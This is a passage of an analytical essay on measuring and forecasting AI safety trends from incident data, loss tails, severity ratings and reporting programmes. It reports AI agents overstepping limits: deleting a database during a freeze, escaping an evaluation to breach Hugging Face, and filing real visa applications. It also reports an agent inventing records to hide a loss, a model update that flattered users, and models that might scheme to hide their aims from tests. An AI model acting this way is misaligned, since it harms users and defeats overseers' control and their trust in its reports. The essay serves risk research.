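A series that starts with Air Canada's refund climbs from a trivial loss to deaths, but one of Uber's driverless test cars had already killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a series that starts there shows no such climb. Leaving out cars and considering only chatbots and agents, which run on similar models, is reasonable but leaves very few cases to compare. The amounts also aren't comparable, since Air Canada's refund followed a ruling and most of the later sums are claims or guesses about settlements.

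A better argument for thickening tails is that AI systems can now do more damage. A chatbot that can only talk about refunds is unlikely to bankrupt an airline. But Trout and colleagues also describe a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database after someone told it to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the loss. The same mistake in a more important database would have done far more damage.

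To test the claim, researchers would have to list each year's known losses above a fixed sum, estimate α for each year and compare the values. There seems to be no published estimate of this kind for AI incidents, because few records state the loss in money. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting from the known losses of a similar system without AI, then adding a small probability of an extreme loss from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts would choose that probability and the heaviness of the tail until data arrive. This is a sensible way to plan for disasters, but it can't show whether tails are thickening, because the tail is based on the experts' assumptions rather than on recorded AI losses.

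### What severity ratings can show

Incident databases usually rate severity instead. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate each incident on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm, such as physical, financial and psychological.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a version from June 2026 with ten categories and 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only 10 had a rating of 5. These ratings only put the incidents in order, so a curve fitted to them would not show how heavy the tail of losses is. The same ratings are consistent with a fairly light tail if a 5 means a loss of $1 million and an extremely heavy one if it means $10 billion.

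Giudici and colleagues respect this limit and measure how strongly the ratings cluster at particular levels. Environmental harm came first on their main measures, but they warn that a high value doesn't imply greater severity. Only one incident in the tracker has had a direct environmental rating above negligible, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, so the cluster consists almost entirely of harmless cases.

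People don't agree very well on the ratings either. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot with ten incidents, two human reviewers each gave 100 severity ratings. Their agreement was 0.31 on a weighted kappa, which counts a three-point disagreement nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. By convention, 0.31 is only "fair". Several language models did as well or better, but their test was easier because the researchers compared them with the ratings the reviewers settled on after discussion, and compared the reviewers with each other before discussion.

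The pilot also provides little evidence about the most severe incidents. A random sample of ten incidents would have only about a 6% chance of including any of the ten with the top rating for financial harm. Language models can also bunch their ratings in a narrow part of the scale, which would make the worst incidents look less severe than they are.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the tracker's count of moderate- or high-severity incidents in several categories rose every year after 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Because this is a count, growing use and press coverage could explain the rise. For toxic and malicious content, the number of "negligible" ratings has fallen each year for seven years. That could mean that the content is getting worse, or that volunteers have stopped submitting trivial examples.

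Abraham and colleagues found a similar hint for driverless cars. They gave 75 incidents weights of 1, 3, 10 or 50 according to severity. The number of incidents per month showed no clear trend in this analysis, but the weighted total rose slightly (p = 0.078). However, 96% of the incidents had one of the two lowest ratings and none had the highest, even though the list included the Uber death and a fatal 2016 Tesla crash. The ratings came from a field about national security, which probably explains why the two deaths didn't count as severe. If each of these early crashes had a weight of 50, the weighted total would probably fall slightly instead of rising.

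### Fitted tails in AI and elsewhere

The closest work to a fitted severity tail for AI measures wrong answers. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open-weight language models 10,000 questions each and had other models score the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident invention). The results show that comparing error rates alone can miss differences in severity. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time, but in the upper part of the scale, each extra point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral.

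A power law like the Pareto formula was not the best fit for any of the 21 models, though a scale that stops at 4 can't show how far a tail extends. The results also depend on the threshold. Larger models tended to have heavier tails when Wang chose a separate threshold for each model, but they had lighter tails when Wang counted all errors, however small.

Cybersecurity has better data on money. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that had hit more than one organisation. They found over 150, including four that had cost about $1 billion or more. Because claims don't reveal the full economic loss, they used the number of victims as a substitute. An event ten times as large was about 5.5 times as rare, which corresponds to an α of 0.74. (Their paper gives 1.74, because it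 uses the exponent for the probability density, which is always higher by 1.)

Taken literally, an α of 0.74 means that the average loss is infinite. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless find their results encouraging. The largest event in their data is MOVEit, a 2023 attack through file-transfer software. They estimate that an event 100 times as large would happen about once in 206 years and cost up to $200 billion, and insurers have survived natural disasters of that size. But the 206-year estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years. It is an average over simulations, and a few extreme ones probably raised it, since the fitted slope alone gives about 127 years. The data also could not rule out a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail and a finite average.

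Henderson and colleagues also cite a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over three decades, in which 82% of the losses came between 1998 and 2004. The world uses far more software now, so catastrophic losses per unit of use seem to have fallen a long way. This is evidence against the claim that software proves danger never declines. But the apparent decline could also be luck, because a few events make up most of the losses in a heavy-tailed record, and those few may have happened early by chance.

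Even the cost of one famous event is uncertain. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Henderson and colleagues use an estimate of $1.7 billion, but Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone.

Some published power laws are unconvincing. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) finds that fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses it examines from financial services that run as software on blockchains. It reports a power law with an exponent of about 1.33 and cites a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation, but a low p-value on that kind of test normally means the data do not fit the curve.

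Experience in other industries suggests that people can make the worst outcomes rarer without knowing the exact shape of the tail. In the 1970s, death and permanent brain damage accounted for 56% of malpractice claims against American anaesthetists. By the 1990s, that share had fallen to 32%, and patient deaths had dropped from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Trout and colleagues credit much of this to a project in which insurers and doctors pooled their claims and worked out safer practices. Nuclear insurers had too few accidents to fit a reliable curve, so they employed engineers and inspected power stations. Trout and colleagues say these insurers' pricing was remarkably accurate by the 1970s.

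### When one flaw strikes everywhere

A flaw in a widely used AI model can affect millions of users on the same day, whereas the death toll of an ordinary plane crash is limited because an aircraft carries only a few hundred people. Aircraft of the same type can share a fault, as Boeing 737 MAX aircraft did, but the two fatal 737 MAX crashes were months apart, and regulators grounded the fleet after the second.

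The incident rate doesn't show whether losses happen separately or all at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 because of an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 100 companies suffer each year, and the total loss stays close to $10 million. Now suppose the companies all use the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of a shared flaw that hits every one of them. The long-run incident rate is the same, but the losses come in a single disaster that totals $1 billion. There is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without any incident, and the system will look safe the whole time.

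Shared flaws also weaken the 3/n rule, which assumes that each use is a separate trial. If the danger is that a new model has a catastrophic flaw, a billion uses of one model may count as little more than one trial. After ten releases without a catastrophe, the risk from the next one could still be as high as 26%.

The AI market is concentrated enough to make this a practical worry. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of business use. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and withdrew it about a week later. Researchers have also demonstrated hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another, but no such attack had caused a major loss when Trout and colleagues wrote.

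Trout and colleagues think the danger is limited because each developer runs several families of models that fail in different ways, most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another supplier, and developers replace large parts of the technology every few months. Backups work well when a model stops responding, but they are much less useful when an agent keeps working and makes plausible mistakes, because nobody knows to switch. Trout and colleagues themselves note that agents often fail silently this way.

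Many small harms can also add up to a large one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, but millions together would rate 4 or 5. California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding small ones together. The MIT tracker also rates incidents one at a time.

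Analysts have to decide in advance when many cases count as one incident. Grouping cases by cause is best for measuring the worst incidents, because it shows how much damage one flaw can do. It also lowers the number of incidents, so analysts should publish the incident rate with and without the grouping. Otherwise a developer could count thousands of harmful images as one incident in the rate and as thousands of minor incidents in the severity figures.

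### Near misses as early evidence

Since catastrophes are rare, it makes sense to study near misses. Trout and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that broke into an AI platform used by more than 40,000 people at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours, it had enough access to rewrite the instructions that controlled the platform's AI. An attacker with that access could have quietly changed the advice that the firm's consultants received.

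Analysts should count near misses separately from harm. An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database has a single level for incidents in which people "were or were almost" killed, so a rise in "severe" incidents could mean more deaths or more near misses.

Near misses are common enough to show a trend early. A fall from 200 to 100 over the same amount of use is very unlikely to be chance, whereas a fall from two disasters to one easily could be. But fewer reported near misses are a sign of progress only if behaviour has improved, and not if staff have stopped reporting.

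Estimating the risk of a catastrophe from near misses is harder. Suppose agents attempt 200 dangerous payments in 100 million tasks, and a final check stops them all. By the 3/n rule, the check could still fail up to 1.5% of the time, which would mean up to three losses per 100 million tasks. Counting the near misses adds nothing here, because 100 million tasks without a loss give the same bound. But engineers can test the check directly. If it stops all of 10,000 staged payments, its failure rate is probably below 0.03%, and the bound drops 50-fold to 0.06 losses per 100 million tasks. That bound holds only if the staged payments resemble the real ones.

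Small failures may also be a poor guide to large ones. Wang fitted a curve to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions. The predictions only weakly matched the models' actual ranking, with a correlation of 0.44. They came within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only 4 of the 21 models and were too low for the other 17. The slope of the curve was about the same for easy and hard questions, but errors of every size were more common on hard questions. For the same reason, an agent's record with small, routine invoices could understate its risk with large, unusual ones.

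Optimists can reply that a disaster is unlikely to come without warning, because they would expect the damage from failures to grow over several years first, giving developers time to respond. Sceptics answer that the probability of a disaster may grow gradually while the damage jumps from one failure to the next.

This disagreement depends on the tail of the loss distribution. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the chance that a record-breaking loss is at least r times the old record is r^(−α). The chance that it is at least ten times the old record is one in 1,000 if α is 3, one in 16 if α is 1.2, and more than one in six if α is 0.74, the value Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events. Even then, most new records would be less than ten times the old one, so the optimists would usually get the warning they expect.

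This calculation assumes that the largest losses have the same causes as the smaller ones. A million cases of chatbots inventing refund policies would reveal almost nothing about the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, because the causes are different. New abilities can also change the risk of the largest losses without any flaw in the model. Trout and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos models, which, without safeguards, can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Near misses are most informative when they share a mechanism with the feared disaster, as when an agent escapes from a test environment but does no damage outside it.

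## Weighing the four measurements together

The four measurements can easily conflict. A developer's incident rate may fall while old failures keep returning, or attacks may get harder to carry out while the worst losses grow. Counting the results for and against learning would treat strong and weak evidence alike, so a forecaster needs a way to weigh each result.

### From four results to one probability

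The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under each forecast:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the learning-curve forecast is right) / P(result if the software-like forecast is right)

A ratio above 1 favours the learning curve, a ratio below 1 favours the software-like forecast, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The forecaster starts with prior odds for the learning curve, multiplies them by the ratio for each result, and converts the final odds into a probability using the formula odds / (1 + odds).

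Suppose a forecaster thinks the two forecasts equally likely, so her prior odds are 1. She then gets four results.

| Result | Chance under learning curve | Chance under software-like course | Ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident rate falls clearly | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| Close variants of old failures keep returning | 30% | 60% | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Attack cost rises for one generation | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
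| Large losses become more frequent per use | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 0.75 |

The final odds are 0.75, so the learning curve has a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. The rise in attack cost is weak evidence because both forecasts predict an initial rise.

All these percentages are judgements, but writing them down lets other people see where they disagree. A critic might say that, because of underreporting, there was a 40% chance that the recorded incident rate would fall even on a software-like course. That would reduce the first ratio to 1.5 and the final probability to 27%.

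The percentages also limit what the forecaster can say later. If a clear fall in the incident rate has a 60% chance under the first forecast and 20% under the second, the absence of a clear fall has chances of 40% and 80%, a ratio of 1/2. So if she would count a clear fall as evidence for the first forecast, she has to count its absence as evidence for the second. If nobody can take a measurement, its ratio is 1 and she leaves it out.

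The prior odds are harder to justify. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to derive priors for a different question, the risk from superhuman AI, from classes of comparable past events. His estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with another precedent. Freitas-Groff replies that some precedents are more plausible than others, and that a prior is only a starting point for updating.

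Forecasters should show how much their conclusion depends on their starting odds, because the four results are too mixed to bring people who start far apart into agreement. Someone who began at 3 to 1 in favour of learning would end at 69%, and someone who began at 1 to 3 would end at 20%.

### When two results are really one

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results are independent once we assume that one of the forecasts is right. If two measurements use the same data, one error can distort both.

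Suppose a forecaster takes the incident rate and the recurrence rate from one company's logs. There is a 20% chance that the company has quietly started to log fewer of its failures, in which case both measurements will look good whether AI safety is following aviation's learning curve or software's record. Otherwise, each measurement has a 70% chance of looking good under the learning curve and a 10% chance under the software-like course.

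| Evidence | Ratio | Probability of learning, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One good result | 2.7 | 73% |
| Two good results, multiplied as if independent | 7.4 | 88% |
| Two good results, calculated correctly | 2.8 | 74% |

The second good result adds almost nothing, because two good results together also make it more likely that the logs are faulty.

A shared cause creates the same problem even when the sources differ. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. An analyst who dated these incidents by their disclosure would see a higher incident rate, a failure type that seemed to be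 spreading and a longer list of serious cases, all because of one round of searching.

Such overlaps can reverse the conclusion. In the worked example, suppose the evidence on recurrence and the evidence on severity both came from a single expensive failure that the developer claimed to have fixed. The forecaster should count that failure only once. If she keeps only the ratio of 1/3, the final odds are 1.5, and the probability of the learning curve rises from 43% to 60%.

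The best protection against double-counting evidence is to take each measurement from a different source. Healey and Jain put more trust in a cybersecurity trend when firms with separate data agree on it. Data from Verizon and SecureWorks supported Mandiant's finding that companies are catching intruders faster, although IBM found a much smaller improvement. Where sources overlap, the forecaster can take the results in order and ask how surprising each one would be to someone who already knew the earlier ones. Abraham and colleagues include Google search trends in their model to separate changes in risk from bursts of public attention. If two measurements both follow those bursts, they should probably share a single ratio.

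### How long a verdict takes

With 100 incidents a year, chance alone typically moves the count by about 10%. That is more than the 7% yearly decline that aviation achieved, so a comparison of two years can't reveal such a trend. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, worked out how many regular surveys biologists need to tell whether an animal population is growing or shrinking. For counts of independent incidents, his approximation becomes

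n³ ≥ 12z² / (r²N)

where n is the number of yearly counts, N is the number of incidents per year, r is the yearly change in the rate, and z is the number of standard errors the forecaster demands. With r = 0.07 and z = 2, the right-hand side is about 98 for 100 incidents a year and 980 for 10. The cube roots are 4.6 and 9.9, so the verdict takes about 5 years in the first case and about 10 in the second. Ten times as much data only halves the wait.

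Even these figures are optimistic. After that many years, a real 7% decline would pass the test only about half the time, because random variation is as likely to hide a trend as to exaggerate it. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998), a study of atmospheric data, uses a 90% chance of detection as its standard, which means replacing z with 3.3 and lengthens the waits to about 7 and 14 years. They get longer if bad months tend to follow bad months, as they will when one faulty model stays in use. A correlation of 0.5 between successive months adds about 44% to the waits.

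AI developers replace their models far sooner than that, sometimes after less than three months. Even at one new model every six months, five years would cover ten models. The incident rate can therefore be used to judge a developer or an industry, but rarely a model that people are still using. Tests of recurrence and attack cost don't depend on incidents, so testing three generations of models would take only a year and a half at that pace. A steeper trend in the incident rate would also show sooner. With ten incidents a year, a 30% annual fall would be detectable in about four years.

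Forecasters can also update before the trend is statistically significant, as long as they update in proportion to the evidence. Suppose use stays constant and incidents fall from 100 to 93, as a 7% decline predicts. That result is only 1.14 times as likely under such a decline as under no change, so it raises a 50% probability of a decline to 53%. If the rate kept falling 7% a year across five yearly counts, the combined ratio would be about 10 and the probability 91%.

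Weatherhead and colleagues found that a permanent jump of unknown size in the record, such as one caused by replacing an instrument, can multiply the years needed by up to 1.59. The effect is largest when the jump comes halfway through the record, and the 5 and 10 years above would then become about 7 and 16. Analysts who ignore the jump may mistake it for part of the trend. Weatherhead and colleagues recommend running the old and new instruments side by side for a while to measure the jump, which avoids much of the delay.

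For AI, analysts need to find out what caused a jump. If a regulator changed the definition of an incident, they should estimate the effect and remove it. They should keep a jump that came from the developer releasing a better model, because much of the learning in AI may happen between one model and the next, and removing those jumps could erase the improvement they are trying to measure.

### Reading mixed results

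Sometimes the measurements disagree because the two forecasts describe different parts of AI safety. Accidents and deliberate attacks are the most obvious candidates, because a criminal adapts to engineers' repairs and a faulty refund agent doesn't. Windows on Theory's blog essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), for example, reports that newer models follow their specifications better, but that developers haven't solved resistance to attack and the improvement hasn't kept pace with the rising stakes.

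Attacks may need to be divided further, by type of attacker. Healey proposes one curve for cyber incidents in general and another for those caused by the hostile states that America wants to deter. Better software should stop many ordinary criminals but would do little to stop a persistent foreign government. An AI forecaster could likewise separate novices who copy a published jailbreak from experts who write their own.

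A third forecast is that accidents will follow aviation's learning curve while attacks follow software's record. It is legitimate if someone states it before the results arrive, and it needs its own prior probability and predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives it 20% and each of the two simple forecasts 40%, then finds that accidents have fallen per unit of use but attacks have not become harder.

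| | Learning curve | Software-like | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that accidents fall | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that attacks don't get harder | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Probability after both results | 32% | 25% | 43% |

The mixed forecast has gone from least likely to most likely because it specified which part would improve. If it had predicted that exactly one part would improve without specifying which, half of its probability would have been on the wrong combination, and it would have risen to just 30%.

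A forecaster who thinks of a split only after seeing the data can still use it, but has to test it on new data. Incidents can be divided by country, product, customer or month, and with enough ways to divide them, one will always produce a group that improves and a group that doesn't. The split should also have a mechanism that explains why the groups differ, as the split between accidents and attacks does.

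Domains with compulsory reporting may differ from those without it, but this comparison is harder to interpret. If driverless cars improve and chatbots seem not to, the reports may have helped companies learn, or they may only have made the learning visible. Driving problems may also be easier to fix. To separate these explanations, researchers could track a domain before and after a reporting law takes effect, using a measure recorded independently of the law, such as deaths or insurance claims. If reporting helps companies learn, that measure should improve more over the following years than it does in similar domains without such a law.

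When accidents and attacks follow different courses, an average of their probabilities is of little use. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool needs the probability for accidents, while a bank giving an agent access to its accounts also needs the probability for attacks.

### A minimal reporting programme

Governments have started to ask for more reports. In October, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put a defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Australia announced plans on 10 November for rapid incident reports and independent evaluations of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

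Fast reporting helps officials respond to an emergency, but forecasters need consistent numbers, and existing laws differ even on which events count. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below their threshold for compulsory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, agrees that the breach was reportable under EU law but warns that future incidents may not be. California's yearly summary will also omit which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) reports for the news site CalMatters, so readers won't be able to compare model generations.

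A useful programme could be quite small. The thresholds below are suggestions, and they assume the same definitions throughout.

| Numbers to publish | Publisher and timing | Evidence for the learning curve | Evidence for the software-like course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses for each model, with tasks by type and length | Developers, every quarter | Power-law exponent b of 0.8 or less over three doublings of use | b of 1 or more |
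| Success rate of secret variants of old failures | Independent testers, at each major release | Falls by at least half over three generations | No fall |
| Hours, money and success rate for new attacks at a fixed budget | A government institute, at each major release | Cost at least doubles over three generations, with up-to-date tools | Cost no higher |
| Every death, and every loss above $1 million, with total use | Regulators and insurers, every year | Halves per unit of use in five years | No fall, or a rise |

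Forecasters would publish their prior odds and the likelihood ratio they assign to each possible result. A forecaster who starts at even odds and assigns a ratio of 3 to each result in the third column would reach 90% after two independent results of that kind. Results between the thresholds get a ratio near 1. Everyone should read the numbers on dates fixed in advance, because people who check constantly and stop at the first striking result will often stop at one that arose by chance.

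The definitions need more care than the thresholds. Hoefer reports that in May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US State Department website. That could count as one incident, two or twenty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists how to count such cases as an unsolved question, along with how to update categories as technology changes while keeping old and new figures comparable. The programme can manage without ideal answers by publishing the count both by event and by cause and, when a category changes, using the old and new versions side by side for a year.

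Dates need fixing in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template includes an incident's "end date" without defining it. It could mean the day the harm stopped or the day the developer repaired the system, and testing for recurrence requires the repair date. Developers should also count reports from users, not only their own alarms. Sidhu and colleagues cite data from Yan and colleagues on cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

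Someone has to put the numbers together. For cybersecurity, Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) proposes measuring harm directly and making one office responsible for counting it. Healey wants Congress to create a Bureau of Cyber Statistics and thinks the measurements might cost several million dollars. An AI version could cost more because it would have to pay for attack tests on every major model, but the total would still be small compared with what the industry spends.

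### If the measures become targets

Once companies know that customers and regulators watch a number, they have a reason to improve the number instead of the system. A developer could record incidents as "user errors", split long tasks into short ones to inflate its usage figures, or protect only the topics on the attack list. Incentives can also push incident counts up. The AI Incident Database ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions, so its totals partly reflect how keen contributors are to compete.

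Gaming makes good results weaker evidence but leaves bad ones as informative as before. Suppose a clear fall in the incident rate has a 60% chance under learning and a 20% chance under the software-like course, and there is also a 25% chance that the developer can produce an apparent fall whatever happens. The chances of seeing a fall rise to 70% and 40%, so the ratio between them drops from 3 to 1.75. The chances of seeing no fall drop to 30% and 60%, but their ratio is 1/2 with or without gaming.

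Secret test variants and random audits of company logs make the measures harder to game. Regulators should punish companies for hiding incidents, not for having many, or the most honest developer will look like the most dangerous. The risk of gaming is a good reason to distrust any single measure, but it's a weaker argument against using four from different publishers, because a company would have to distort all four in the same direction.

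### If capabilities jump

A trend can also end. Years of evidence about chatbots may be of little use in judging agents that run a company's accounts, and no reporting scheme can remove that problem. But forecasters can include the chance of a break in their estimates. If the evidence supports an 80% probability that AI safety is following the learning curve, but there is a 30% chance of a break that would return the forecaster to even odds, the probability for the coming period is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71%.

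Forecasters also have to say beforehand what would count as a jump. Otherwise either side could dismiss an unwelcome result by claiming that a new era had begun. One possible rule is that a jump has occurred when a model usually succeeds at a class of dangerous tasks that its predecessor never completed. GPT-6 Astra met that standard when it broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. After a jump, forecasters would keep the old record but start a second one.

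Some jumps could damage the measurements. Windows on Theory warns that if models began to scheme, hiding their real aims from developers, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they are already quite aware of their situation. All the tests might then improve together without the models becoming safer. A forecaster who multiplied the ratios would become more confident just as the evidence became worthless. This is another reason to include figures for deaths and financial losses, which a model can't improve by behaving well only during tests.

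Other incidents could happen outside the programme's reach. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a worm that spreads by itself from one device to another and adapts its strategy as it goes. Matias and Zhang argue from such cases that incident reporting has to extend beyond the leading developers. Frontier companies would not see such a worm's logs, so the programme would also need reports from its victims and from the companies that defend their networks.
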